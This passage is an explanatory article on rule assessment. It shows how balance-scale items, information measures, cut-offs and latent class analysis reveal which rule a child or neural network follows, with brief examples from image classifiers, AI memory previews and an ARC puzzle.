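# Diagnosing which rule a neural network follows using items where candidate rules disagree

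## What does rule assessment reveal that an accuracy score hides?

Rule assessment is a method for working out which procedure a person or machine follows when answering a set of questions. The American psychologist Robert Siegler developed it in the 1970s to study how children reason. The investigator lists several procedures a child might plausibly follow, works out the answers each would produce, and looks for the procedure whose answers, right and wrong, match the child's. Researchers have since applied the method to artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn a task from examples. A network can score well on a test without following the procedure its makers intended, and they cannot tell this from the score alone.

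A rule here is a procedure that assigns an answer to every item in a task. A heuristic is a rule that is simpler than the correct one and sometimes wrong. Candidate rules are the ones the investigator lists in advance as possible descriptions of the answers. Much of the early work was about a single physics puzzle, small enough that a reader can check every rule and score by hand.

### The balance scale task

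A balance scale is a beam resting on a central fulcrum, with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter stacks identical weights on one peg on each side while a pin or a pair of blocks holds the beam level. The child then predicts whether the left side will go down, the right side will go down, or the beam will stay level when it is released. The experimenter usually doesn't tell the child whether the prediction was right.

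The correct answer depends on torque, the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the fulcrum, counted in pegs. The torque rule is to compare this product for the two sides. Three weights on the second peg give a torque of 6 and two weights on the fourth peg give 8, so the beam tips towards the smaller pile. Few people work out the rule unaided. Most know that weight and distance both matter but find it hard to combine them. *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam* (Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well, 1986) reports that about 20% of adults over several experiments gave answers that fitted the rule, although Siegler taught it to three ten-year-olds who then used it successfully.

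The Swiss psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced the balance scale task in 1958. Zimmerman (1999), in *A Network Interpretation Approach to the Balance Scale Task*, describes how children explored a beam with 28 holes on each arm, or one with a sliding basket on each side, and how Piaget inferred stages of development from what they said in conversation. But children may understand more than they can explain. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, give two reasons: talking with the experimenter may confuse a child, and language may develop later than the reasoning it has to express. Siegler therefore wanted a test in which children only had to choose among three answers. He also reduced the apparatus to four pegs on each side.

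According to Jansen and colleagues, Siegler identified his rules by asking children how they solved the problems, so that he could design a test that would detect the rules from the children's choices alone. He also reported that the children's explanations matched their answers. A small neural network can't be interviewed, so anyone applying the method to one has to find candidate rules another way.

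### Four rules and six item types

Siegler published four candidate rules in 1976 and developed them further in a monograph of 1981. Each is a short chain of yes-or-no decisions.

A child following Rule I compares only the number of weights on each side, and predicts that the side with more will go down or, if the numbers are equal, that the beam will balance. Rule II is the same except that when the numbers are equal, the child picks the side with the greater distance, if there is one. A child following Rule III always considers both weight and distance, and answers correctly unless they point to opposite sides. In that case the child has no method for deciding and "muddles through", which Siegler treated as a guess among the three answers when making his predictions. Rule IV is the torque rule, which multiplies weight by distance. Later researchers proposed other rules, chiefly an addition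 rule, in which the child adds weight and distance instead.

Siegler sorted balance problems into six item types to tell the four rules apart. Within each type, each rule makes one characteristic prediction. Three types are simple. On balance items both sides are identical, on weight items only the number of weights differs, and on distance items only the distance differs. The other three are conflict items, which have more weight on one side and more distance on the other, and they are named for the outcome. The side with more weight goes down on a conflict-weight item, the side with more distance goes down on a conflict-distance item, and the beam stays level on a conflict-balance item.

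The table shows an example of each type and the percentage of correct answers each rule predicts. The percentages follow *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015). The last row is the average for a test with equal numbers of each type.

| Item type | Example: left side / right side | Correct answer | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
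| Balance | 3 weights on peg 2 / 3 on peg 2 | Level | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 on peg 2 / 2 on peg 2 | Left | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 on peg 4 / 3 on peg 1 | Left | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 4 on peg 2 / 2 on peg 3 | Left | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 on peg 1 / 2 on peg 4 | Right | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 2 on peg 3 / 3 on peg 2 | Level | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
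| Whole test | | | 50 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100 |

A diagnostic item is one on which at least two candidate rules give different answers. Balance and weight items are not diagnostic here, since all four rules answer them correctly. They are still useful, because a child who fails them is probably following none of the four. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, use the name Rule 0 for such a child, who guesses throughout and so gets about 33% right on every item type.

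### Two children with the same score

Siegler's 1981 test had 24 items, four of each type. A child following Rule I gets the balance, weight and conflict-weight items right, for a score of 12, or 50%. A child following Rule II also gets the distance items right, for a score of 16, or 66.7%. A child following Rule III gets all 12 simple items right and guesses on the 12 conflict items. One guess in three is correct on average, so the expected score is also 16.

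The two children who score 66.7% give similar answers on the simple items but differ on the conflict items. The child following Rule II gets every conflict-weight item right and every other conflict item wrong. The child following Rule III guesses on the conflict items and gets a few right, spread across all three types. The guesser's total is exactly 16 only about a quarter of the time, but the chance of guessing all four conflict-weight items right and all eight of the others wrong is about 1 in 2,000. Either rule can therefore easily produce a total of 16, but only Rule II is likely to produce that pattern of answers.

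Rules II and III tie whenever the three conflict types are equally common, even if the simple types appear in different numbers. Rule II gets every item of one conflict type right and none of the other two, while Rule III gets a third of each type right on average. Siegler's 1976 test had 30 items, four of each simple type and six of each conflict type, so both rules have an expected score of 60%. Making the test harder by using only conflict items, in equal numbers of each type, does not break the tie. Rules I, II and III then all have an expected score of 33%, as does a child who guesses at everything.

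The total also hides a decline. Suppose a child moves from Rule II to Rule III between tests. Performance on conflict-weight items falls from 100% to 33%, while performance on conflict-distance and conflict-balance items rises from 0% to 33% on each. The total stays the same, even though the child now considers distance on every problem and does worse on conflict-weight items as a result. If the child later reaches Rule IV, conflict-weight performance climbs back to 100%. Zimmerman describes this predicted course as U-shaped. A five-year-old who ignores distance should therefore beat many older children on conflict-weight items. This odd prediction is useful because it would not follow from a theory in which children simply improve with age.

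An accuracy score also hides which wrong answer the child gave. On the distance item in the table, a child following Rule I should say that the beam will stay level, because the piles are equal. A child who says that the right side will go down is just as wrong, but that error does not fit any of the four rules. Zimmerman explains that Siegler diagnosed Rule I only if a child made the errors that rule predicts on distance items.

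Hardiman and colleagues report that Siegler gave the 30-item test to 120 children and adolescents, from kindergarten to the last year of school, and that the answers of 107 fitted one of the four rules. Among the 5- and 6-year-olds, 23 of 30 fitted Rule I. Of the 90 older participants, 48 fitted Rule III. Only 5 of the 30 oldest, aged 16 and 17, fitted the torque rule. Some participants could experiment with the beam beforehand or had watched 36 problems play out, and they did about as well as those who had done neither.

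The rules fitted 89% of the answer patterns, which is good evidence that they describe something real in how children respond. The evidence is stronger for Rule I, which makes a definite prediction on every item, than for Rule III, which predicts guessing on half the item types. Hardiman and colleagues point out that people using various other methods, including the addition rule, could also have met the requirements for Rule III. The largest group of older participants may therefore be a mixture of people using different methods.

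### Networks and the data that train them

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them, and passes a number on. Every connection has a strength, and the strengths determine how the network turns an input into an answer. These strengths are usually called "weights", which can be confusing in a discussion of balance scales. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) write that a network of this kind stores its knowledge in the connections.

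*Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena* (Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt, 1994) describes a network trained on the balance scale that needs only four input units and two output units to start. The inputs are the number of weights on each side and their distance from the fulcrum, each a whole number from 1 to 5. If the first output is high and the second is low, the network predicts that the left side goes down. The reverse means that the right side goes down, and two values near zero mean that the beam balances. The network can add units between input and output as it learns.

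To train a network, a program shows it a problem, compares its output with the correct one, and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. The program repeats this over many rounds with many problems, which are called the training data. Researchers hold back other problems, the test data, to measure afterwards how well the network does on items it has not practised. Nobody writes a rule into the network. The programmers choose the examples and the procedure for reducing error, and that procedure accepts any connection strengths that reduce the error on those examples.

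Training data often leave several rules almost equally successful. With five pegs and up to five weights on each side, there are 625 possible balance-scale problems. Shultz and colleagues began with 100 of them, each chosen with a 90% chance of having equal distances on both sides. Such a problem is a balance item if the weights are also equal and a weight item if they differ. Following an earlier model by the psychologist James McClelland, they reasoned that children often lift different numbers of things but rarely place things at measured distances from a fulcrum. All four of Siegler's rules answer every balance and weight item correctly, so on average nine-tenths of the training data cannot be used to tell the rules apart.

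The remaining tenth of the training data does little to separate the four rules. Of the 500 problems with unequal distances, 100 are distance items, 200 have more weight and more distance on the same side, and 200 are conflict items. Rule I is right whenever the side with more weight goes down, which happens in 288 of the 500. If the remaining tenth is drawn evenly from these problems, the expected accuracy on the whole training set is about 96% for Rule I, 98% for Rule II, 97% for Rule III and 100% for Rule IV. On the test with equal numbers of each item type, Rule I scores 50%. If the training data had consisted only of balance and weight items, all four rules would have scored 100%, and the data could not have distinguished the torque rule from simply counting weights.

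A held-out test has the same problem if its items have the same make-up as the training data. A network that followed Rule I would score about 96% there too. Such a test can show whether the network has merely memorised its examples, but not which rule it has learned. To find that out, the investigator needs items that the training data seldom or never contained, known as out-of-distribution items. In the training data just described, conflict items make up about 4% of the problems and conflict-balance items about one in 200, whereas half of Siegler's 24-item test consists of conflict items. A test built to separate the rules will often be out of distribution because, if the items that separate them had been common in training, the wrong rules would have produced large errors and training would have pushed the network away from them.

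Training also involves chance. The program that trained the balance-scale network picked the training problems at random and gave each new unit random starting connection strengths. A seed is the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run, so repeating the run with the same seed gives the same network. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during a run. Testing several seeds is a little like testing several children, and testing successive checkpoints of one run is like testing the same child at successive ages. A diagnosis of one network at one checkpoint applies to that copy, and a network trained on the same data with another seed may have learned a different rule.

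### Following a rule and using one

The word "rule" can refer to a pattern in a system's answers or to something inside the system that produces them. Schapiro and McClelland draw this distinction for children. A rule may simply describe a child's behaviour, or the child may explicitly represent the rule, retrieve it from memory, and answer as he or she does because of it. Shultz and Takane (2007) used the terms "rule following" and "rule use" in the title of a paper on the balance scale. Here, a system follows a rule if it gives the answers the rule predicts, and it uses the rule if an internal representation of it produces those answers.

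A program that multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products uses the torque rule. A program that looks up the correct answer in a stored list of all 625 problems gives identical answers on those problems, so it also follows the rule, but without using it.

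## How are items built so that the candidate rules disagree?

The balance scale has so few possible problems that an investigator can work out every candidate rule's answer to every one of them before testing anybody. Building a test then takes five steps, which are the same for any task small enough to list in full:

1. List the candidate rules, including any wrong rule that would earn a high score.
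2. Compute each rule's answer to every possible item.
3. Group the items by which rules they separate.
4. Draw the test items from those groups, not at random from the whole pool.
5. Balance everything else that could affect the answers, such as how close the two sides are or which side is correct.

Leaving a rule out at step 1 undermines the later steps, because people don't look for items that separate a rule they haven't thought of from the others. Siegler's four rules, for example, didn't include one that gives the correct answer to more than nine problems in ten.

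### The addition rule

Under the addition rule, a person adds weight and distance on each side and predicts that the side with the larger sum will go down, or that the beam will balance if the sums are equal. On the scale with five pegs and up to five weights, this gives the right answer for all 425 problems that are not conflict items. *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task* (Dandurand and Shultz, 2009) reports that it also solves 148 of the 200 conflict items. Addition is therefore right on 573 of the 625 problems, or 91.7%, and only the other 52 separate it from the torque rule.

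The addition and torque rules agree so often because they make similar comparisons. On a conflict item, one side has more weights and the other has its weights farther out. Addition compares the difference in weight with the difference in distance, while torque compares the ratios, and the larger difference usually has the larger ratio too. The rules disagree when the left side has 2 weights on peg 3 and the right side has 4 weights on peg 1. Both differences are 2, so the sums are equal at 5 and addition predicts balance. But the distance ratio is 3 to 1 and the weight ratio is only 2 to 1, so the torques are 6 and 4 and the left side goes down. Rules I and II both predict that the right side goes down, because it has more weights.

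A random test is a poor way to identify someone who adds. Addition gives the wrong answer on only 52 of the 625 problems. A random set of 24 includes about two of them on average, and about one set in eight includes none. Siegler's design has more conflict items, but four random problems of each of his six types still include only about three of the 52. Addition gives the correct answer to every example in the table of item types above.

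A person who always adds can receive different labels depending on which items are drawn for the test. Shultz and colleagues diagnosed the torque rule when a network answered at least 20 of 24 items correctly. A person who adds will meet that criterion if the test has four or fewer of the 52 problems on which adding gives the wrong answer. With five or more, the score drops below 20 and the diagnosis usually becomes Rule III, because the person answers all the simple items correctly but gets many of the conflict items wrong.

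Dandurand and Shultz write that many older experiments and most computer models ignored the addition rule. In *The Balance-Scale Dilemma*, Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989) gave high-school students a multiple-choice questionnaire and scored it with both Siegler's rules and a longer list that included addition and a "qualitative proportionality" rule. Siegler's scoring had put a mixed group of students under Rule III, as Hardiman and colleagues had suspected.

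Later researchers split each conflict type in two, according to whether addition solves the item. Hofman and colleagues analysed a paper test with five types of item, five of each: weight items, distance items, conflict-weight items that addition gets wrong, and conflict-distance and conflict-balance items that addition gets right. Someone who adds fails only the conflict-weight items, which children following Rule I get right easily. Someone following Rule II fails the conflict-distance and conflict-balance items, someone following Rule I also fails the distance items, and someone who uses torque gets every item right. Each of these rules therefore produces its own pattern of answers across the 25 items, and a child who guesses on conflict items should match none of them closely.

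Dandurand and Shultz instead tested their networks on separate sets. One contained all 148 conflict problems that addition solves, and another contained 27 of the 52 that it does not, since they had used the other 25 in training. A high score on the first set and a low score on the second would suggest a rule like addition.

Shultz and colleagues also considered what they called the critical dimension rule. A person following it finds whether the two sides differ more in weight or in distance and picks the side that leads on that dimension, using weight if the differences are equal. Like addition, this rule is right on exactly 573 of the 625 possible problems, so the two rules would earn the same score on a test that contained all of them. They disagree on 60 problems, the conflict items on which the lead in weight equals the lead in distance. For example, with 2 weights on peg 3 on the left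 and 4 on peg 1 on the right, the critical dimension rule predicts the right side and addition predicts balance.

There could be more candidate rules. *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (van der Maas and Jansen, 2003) found signs of a further "buggy" rule in people's response times. Networks may also need candidates that nobody has proposed for children. *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues, 2007) reported that networks trained on the task tended to acquire rules "never previously seen". An investigator can prepare for this by including a few items from every group, even those the current candidates don't require.

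### Measuring the information in an item

Some items narrow the list of candidate rules more than others. Suppose that Rule I, Rule II, addition and torque are equally likely before the test, and that every answer follows the rule being used. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so identifying one of four equally likely rules takes 2 bits.

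An item's expected information is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each answer. For 2 weights on peg 3 against 4 on peg 1, two of the four rules predict "right", so that answer has probability 1/2. "Balance" and "left" each have probability 1/4, so the item gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. On a distance item, Rule I predicts balance and the other three rules predict the side with more distance, which gives 0.81 bits. All four rules agree on a balance item, so it gives 0 bits.

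Applying the four rules to all 625 problems produces six groups:

| How the rules divide | Problems | Bits | Example: left side / right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 389 | 0 | 3 on peg 2 / 3 on peg 2 |
| Rule I differs from the other three | 100 | 0.81 | 3 on peg 4 / 3 on peg 1 |
| Addition differs from the other three | 24 | 0.81 | 2 on peg 2 / 1 on peg 3 |
| Torque differs from the other three | 6 | 0.81 | 5 on peg 1 / 3 on peg 2 |
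| Rules I and II give one answer, addition and torque another | 84 | 1 | 3 on peg 1 / 2 on peg 4 |
| Rules I and II give one answer, addition a second, torque a third | 22 | 1.5 | 2 on peg 3 / 4 on peg 1 |

These rules all give the same answer on more than 60% of the problems, including 64 conflict-weight items. A conflict between weight and distance therefore does not guarantee that an item can separate the rules on a given list.

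No single item can identify all four rules, because there are only three possible answers, but two items are enough. Suppose one item has 2 weights on peg 3 on the left and 4 weights on peg 1 on the right. The answer "left" identifies the torque rule, and "balance" identifies the addition rule. "Right" fits both Rule I and Rule II, which a distance item can then separate. Using the distance item only when it is needed takes 1.5 items on average. Starting with the distance item takes 1.75, because its answer can identify only Rule I.

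It takes more items to identify a person's rule when one of the candidates involves guessing. With Rule III as a fifth equally likely candidate, some of the variation in the answers comes from guessing and carries no information about the rule. The expected information is then the formula above minus the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the rule were known. The best item gives 1.21 of the 2.32 bits needed to pick one rule from five. A guesser gives the torque rule's answer to one item a third of the time, but to four items in a row only once in 81. Slips have a similar effect, which is why tests contain several items of each type.

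### Balancing the other causes of an answer

Items that separate two rules may also differ in other ways that affect the answers. On the balance scale, the main worry is the difference in torque between the two sides. Children find problems easier when this difference is large. Across all 625 problems, it averages 6 for weight and distance items but only 4.25 for conflict items that tip. A child who fails conflict items might be confused by the conflict, or might find small differences hard to judge.

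Shultz and colleagues criticised Siegler's tests and McClelland's simulations for mixing up these two explanations. They cited an experiment by Ferretti and Butterfield in which between 5% and 37% of children aged 6 to 11 were at the highest stage, depending on the torque differences in the test. Those differences should not matter to anyone applying the torque rule correctly.

To fix this, they sorted the problems into four levels by torque difference (1, 2–5, 6–9 and 10–20) and drew one item of each type from every level. This can only work for the four types that tip, since the torque difference on balance and conflict-balance items is always zero. For those four types, a low score on one type can no longer be due to that type having smaller torque differences than the others.

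But the balanced test does a poor job of distinguishing addition from torque. Shultz and colleagues also applied the addition rule to every possible problem. On the five-peg scale, it gives the correct answer on 64% of problems with a torque difference of 1, 92% of those with a difference of 4, and all of those with a difference of 5 or more. The 52 problems on which addition and torque disagree therefore all have torque differences below 5, and none fall in the two upper levels. Someone who adds would miss only about two of the 24 items on average and would usually be diagnosed as using torque.

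A better comparison is between conflict items that addition solves and conflict items that it gets wrong, matched for torque difference. There are enough items to do this, since addition solves at least as many as it gets wrong at each torque difference from 1 to 4. Someone who only finds small torque differences hard should do about equally badly on both sets, while someone who adds should fail only the items that addition gets wrong.

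A network that prefers one answer can also appear to follow a rule. On 40 of the 52 problems, addition predicts balance but the beam tips, so a network that answers "balance" whenever the sides are close will look as if it is adding. The investigator can check for this with the eight problems on which addition predicts the wrong side. In one of them, 2 weights on peg 3 have a sum of 5 and a torque of 6, while 1 weight on peg 5 has a sum of 6 and a torque of 5. Including the mirror image of every item keeps a preference for left or right from being mistaken for a rule.

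### Selecting items by formula

Psychologists who study decisions have a standard procedure for selecting items. In a typical task, a person chooses between two options using four cues, some more reliable than others. One strategy is to follow the most reliable cue that favours one option over the other. Another is to choose the option that more cues favour.

Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, compute what every strategy predicts for every task. For each task, they measure the distance between each pair of strategies' predictions and average these distances over all pairs. They then select the tasks with the highest averages. Finally, they check that each pair has at least one chosen task that separates it well, and replace tasks if a pair has none.

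The balance scale shows why this check is needed. The 106 problems worth 1 or 1.5 bits are the most informative in the table, but Rules I and II agree on all of them, so a test made only of these problems could not tell the two rules apart.

Jekel and colleagues tried the method on simulated people, each following one of five strategies, with 10% to 25% of choices switched at random. Each simulated person saw six cue patterns ten times. Using only the choices, the analysis identified the right strategy 76.1% of the time with selected patterns, 41.6% with randomly sampled ones, and 18.4% with the least diagnostic ones. Adding decision times and confidence ratings raised accuracy to 92.9% with selected patterns and 89.3% with random ones, so good items matter most when the investigator has only choices. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulated people always followed a strategy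 on the list and real people may not.

The choice of test items changed how well the priority heuristic, a simple rule for choosing between gambles, appeared to perform. It seemed to do well against established theories, but it made the same prediction as one of them on 89% of the items. According to Jekel and colleagues, its performance fell dramatically when other researchers used more items on which the heuristic and that theory disagreed.

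Unusual problems chosen this way cannot show how accurate someone is on ordinary ones, and people may change strategy when they face a run of strange questions. Jekel and colleagues suggest mixing in ordinary items as distractors. Strategy changes are less of a problem for a network with fixed connection strengths that receives each item separately, because one item cannot affect its answer to the next. The difference between diagnostic and ordinary items still matters when the investigator reports the score.

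### Choosing the next item from the answers so far

An adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next item. The investigator drops the rules that the answers contradict, then picks the item that divides the rest most evenly. If an item has two possible answers and the remaining rules are equally likely, an even split gives the most information.

Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, apply this to AI assistants that remember facts about their users, such as that someone bought a desk for a temporary workspace. The user sets a rule for when the assistant may use that fact, and can check the rule by previewing one request that it allows and one that it blocks. Tonni and Shahid define six possible rules for a one-off choice like the desk purchase, and twelve for an explicitly stated preference.

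In most previews, the blocked request is uninformative. Suppose the user's rule lets the assistant recall the purchase and use it for recommendations about the workspace, but not for other tasks. Of 16 possible requests, this rule allows three and blocks 13, so pairing each allowed request with each blocked one gives 39 possible previews. In 36 of them, all six rules would block the blocked request, so it eliminates none of them. Such requests are like balance items, which everyone following any of Siegler's rules gets right. On average, a preview leaves 3.2 of the six rules possible, and no preview identifies the right one.

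Three well-chosen requests are enough to identify any of the six rules, and four are enough for the twelve. Fewer would not work, because two yes-or-no answers can form only four patterns and three can form only eight. Choosing each item based on earlier answers starts to help when some permissions depend on others. For a larger set of 25 rules, a fixed list needs six items and an adaptive test needs at most five. For a set of 77 rules, a fixed list needs nine and an adaptive test at most seven.

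However, the even split can leave the question of interest unanswered. For a stated preference, it leaves three rules after two questions: one forbids recommendations, one allows them for the original task, and one allows them for any task. The user still doesn't know whether the desk will affect suggestions for a new home. A single question about another task would have settled that, though it would have left more rules overall. Similarly, an investigator who only wants to know whether a network adds or multiplies should start with one of the 52 problems that separate those rules, regardless of how well it separates the others.

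### Making items by optimisation

Images, unlike balance-scale problems, are too numerous to list. Ordinary images are also poor diagnostic items, because two accurate classifiers are usually both right and so agree on most of the images in a standard test.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore generated images on which networks disagree. They wanted to know which network recognises images most as people do, so here the networks are the candidates and the people are the ones being diagnosed. For networks A and B and the handwritten digits 3 and 7, they gave each image a score equal to the smallest of four numbers:

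- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that the image contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

The score is high only if A classifies the image as a 7 and not a 3, while B does the opposite. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial enough if it scored at least 0.75. They would have preferred to choose images by expected information, as in the balance-scale calculation above, but found this too difficult for large networks without strong assumptions.

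Thirty people were shown 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair among nine networks, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The two networks in a pair classify each controversial image differently, so a person's answer has to count against at least one of them, and it often counted against both. When two standard classifiers disagreed, the image usually didn't look like any digit, although each network classified it as one with high confidence.

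The network that best predicted people's answers overall learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image. On the ordinary digits alone, the standard classifiers did better. The ranking therefore depended on the items, and neither set is enough on its own to rank the networks. None of the nine networks predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did, so none of them uses the same rule as people.

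Golan and colleagues also point out that they tested only one trained copy of each network. An image optimised on that copy may depend on a quirk that training from another seed would not have produced. Repeating the process with several seeds would show which disagreements are specific to one copy.

### Examples that fit two rules

The same problem arises when a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) analyses puzzle 3a301edc, in which the solver must draw a border around nested coloured shapes. The hard part is working out how thick the border should be.

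Two rules fit all five examples, giving border thicknesses of 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1. Under the geometric rule, the border is as thick as the side of the innermost shape if that shape is a square, and one cell thinner than its shorter side if it is a rectangle. Under the arithmetic rule, the thickness is the larger of the gap between the shapes and the difference between the code numbers of their colours, with an exception for a single cell. For the new grid, the geometric rule gives 4, which is correct, and the arithmetic rule gives 5.

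Moghe and Chin had the language model DeepSeek V3.2 write programs to solve the puzzle. In their simpler system, all five attempts settled on the arithmetic rule, matched every example, and drew the same wrong border. More practice on the five examples could not have helped, because both rules give the same output on all of them. In a second system, which let the model go back and look for a different kind of pattern, one attempt in five found the geometric rule.

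A diagnostic item would have been easy to make once both rules were written down. One example has a 2 × 2 square and a gap of 1. If it were recoloured so that the code numbers differed by 5, the arithmetic rule would give 5 and the geometric rule would still give 2. The new grid doesn't test the whole geometric rule either. Its innermost shape is a square, and only one of the five examples has a rectangle, which measures 4 × 3. For that rectangle, "the longer side minus two" and "the shorter side minus one" both give 2. A 6 × 3 rectangle would separate them, with predicted thicknesses of 4 and 2.

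## How does a pattern of answers become a diagnosis?

Few test-takers give exactly the answers that a rule predicts. A child who counts weights may miscount a pile, and a half-trained network may follow a rule on most items but not all. The investigator has to decide how closely the answers must match a rule, and which rule to choose when several match closely. Siegler used fixed cut-offs to decide. Later researchers used statistical models, which make some of these decisions less arbitrary.

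### Cut-offs for a 24-item test

Shultz and colleagues adapted Siegler's cut-offs for their networks. Their test had four items of each of the six types, and a network had to meet every condition in a row of this table to receive that diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Minimum correct | Maximum correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 10 of the 12 balance, weight and conflict-weight items | 2 of the other 12 |
| Rule II | 13 of the 16 balance, weight, distance and conflict-weight items | 2 of the other 8 |
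| Rule III | 10 of the 12 balance, weight and distance items | 9 of the 12 conflict items |
| Rule IV | 20 of all 24 items | No maximum |

The conditions allow for a few slips, but the number they allow is based on a guess about how often people slip. Someone who always multiplies, and slips at random on one item in ten, will get at least 20 items right about 91% of the time. If the same person slips on one item in five, the figure falls to 46%. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (Jansen and van der Maas, 1997) likewise criticises Siegler's method for using an arbitrary criterion to assign a person to a rule.

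One lucky answer can also change the diagnosis. A network that follows Rule I perfectly gets 12 of the 16 items in the Rule II row right, one short of the minimum. If it also gets one distance item right, it meets both conditions for Rule II, even though it fails the other three distance items. Siegler guarded against this by requiring at least three of the four distance items to be right for Rule II or Rule III, and at least three to be wrong for Rule I.

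These counts also don't record which wrong answer the network gave. Shultz and colleagues marked an item correct if both of the network's outputs were within 0.25 of their targets, and incorrect otherwise. An error that Rule I predicts therefore counts the same as any other error.

One advantage of the cut-offs is that a test-taker can fail all of them. Fewer than one pure guesser in a thousand would meet the conditions for any of the four rules.

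### One pattern that fits two rules

A perfect Rule II pattern also meets the conditions for Rule III, because it has all 12 simple items right and 4 of the 12 conflict items right, below Rule III's maximum of 9. Almost every other pattern that qualifies for Rule II also qualifies for Rule III. The only exceptions have exactly three errors on the simple items and none on the conflict-weight items.

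The investigator therefore has to decide which rule takes priority. Shultz and colleagues checked for Rule IV first, then Rule II, Rule III and Rule I. They put Rule II ahead of Rule III because Rule II makes a definite prediction about conflict-weight items, whereas a child following Rule III only guesses on them.

This order still produces a lot of errors. Someone who follows Rule III gets every simple item right and guesses on every conflict item. About 38% of the time, this person will qualify for Rule II by getting at least one of the four conflict-weight items right and no more than two of the other eight conflict items. The opposite order is worse, because it labels everyone who follows Rule II perfectly as Rule III. It would be better to also require at least three correct answers on the four conflict-weight items for Rule II. That would cut the 38% to about 5%, and someone following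 Rule II with a 10% error rate would still meet the new condition 95% of the time.

Shultz and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They trained networks of the same design as before and scored them under four schemes: with or without Siegler's extra conditions on distance items, and with priority for Rule II or Rule III. Under three of the schemes, the most common sequence of diagnoses during training was Rule I, II, III, IV. Under the fourth, which combined Siegler's conditions with priority for Rule III, it was I, III, IV.

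The cut-offs can explain why Rule II mostly disappeared. When Rule III takes priority, a network can be labelled Rule II only if it makes exactly three errors on the simple items. A network that is starting to use distance makes three errors when it gets its first distance item right but still misses the other three. Siegler's conditions exclude that pattern because they require three correct distance items.

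Under every scoring scheme, some networks skipped a rule or went back to an earlier one, but the higher rules tended to appear later in training. It is therefore fairly safe to say that these networks progress through the rules in order, but whether they pass through a Rule II stage depends much more on the scoring. Shultz and colleagues add that psychologists hadn't acknowledged the overlap between the two rules, so it is unclear how earlier studies of children dealt with it.

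### Letting the answers define the groups

Jansen and colleagues credit David Rindskopf with proposing latent class analysis in 1987 as a way to avoid arbitrary cut-offs. This is a statistical model that explains answer patterns by a small number of unobserved groups, or classes, each with its own answer probabilities. The model gives the probability of a complete set of answers as

P(r) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c) × … × P(rₙ | c)

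Here r is the list of one test-taker's answers, r₁ to rₙ, to the n items. Each answer is "left", "right" or "balance". P(c) is the share of test-takers in class c. P(r₁ | c) is the probability that a member of class c gives the answer r₁ to item 1, and so on for the other items. The sum runs over all the classes.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within a class, a person's answers to different items are independent. In a mixed group of children, those who fail one distance item tend to fail the others too, because some of the children follow Rule I. But among children who all follow Rule I, the rare correct answers to distance items should be slips, unrelated to one another.

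A computer program searches for the class sizes and answer probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. The investigator can fix some probabilities in advance to test a particular rule. In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen describe Siegler's method as similar to a very restricted form of this analysis. If the investigator leaves the probabilities free, the analysis can find groups nobody had thought of, but the investigator then has to work out what rule, if any, each group was following.

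#### Choosing the number of classes

A model with more classes can always fit the data at least as well, even if the extra classes only describe chance differences between people. Researchers often choose the number with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and N is the number of observations. A better fit lowers the BIC and estimating more quantities raises it, so the preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC.

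Hofman and colleagues fitted models with one to ten classes to the answers of 779 children on a paper test. When the models let torque differences affect the answers, the BIC (lower is better) was 12,336 with eight classes, 12,315 with nine and 12,373 with ten, so the researchers chose nine. A nine-class model without the torque effect had an even lower BIC of 12,152.

Van der Heijden, 't Hart and Dessens (2020), in *A parametric bootstrap procedure to perform statistical tests in latent class analysis*, object to this use of the BIC because it relies on statistics whose large-sample behaviour is unknown in this setting. The data can be very sparse. A balance-scale test with sixteen items and three possible answers to each allows about 43 million answer patterns, so 779 children can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

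Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend a parametric bootstrap instead. To compare eight classes with nine, for example, the investigator fits the eight-class model and generates many artificial data sets from it. The investigator then fits both models to each artificial set to see how much a ninth class improves the fit when there are really only eight. If the improvement in the real data is larger than in nearly all the artificial sets, the ninth class is probably worth keeping.

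#### Assigning a test-taker to a class

Once the model has been fitted, the probability that a person belongs to class c is

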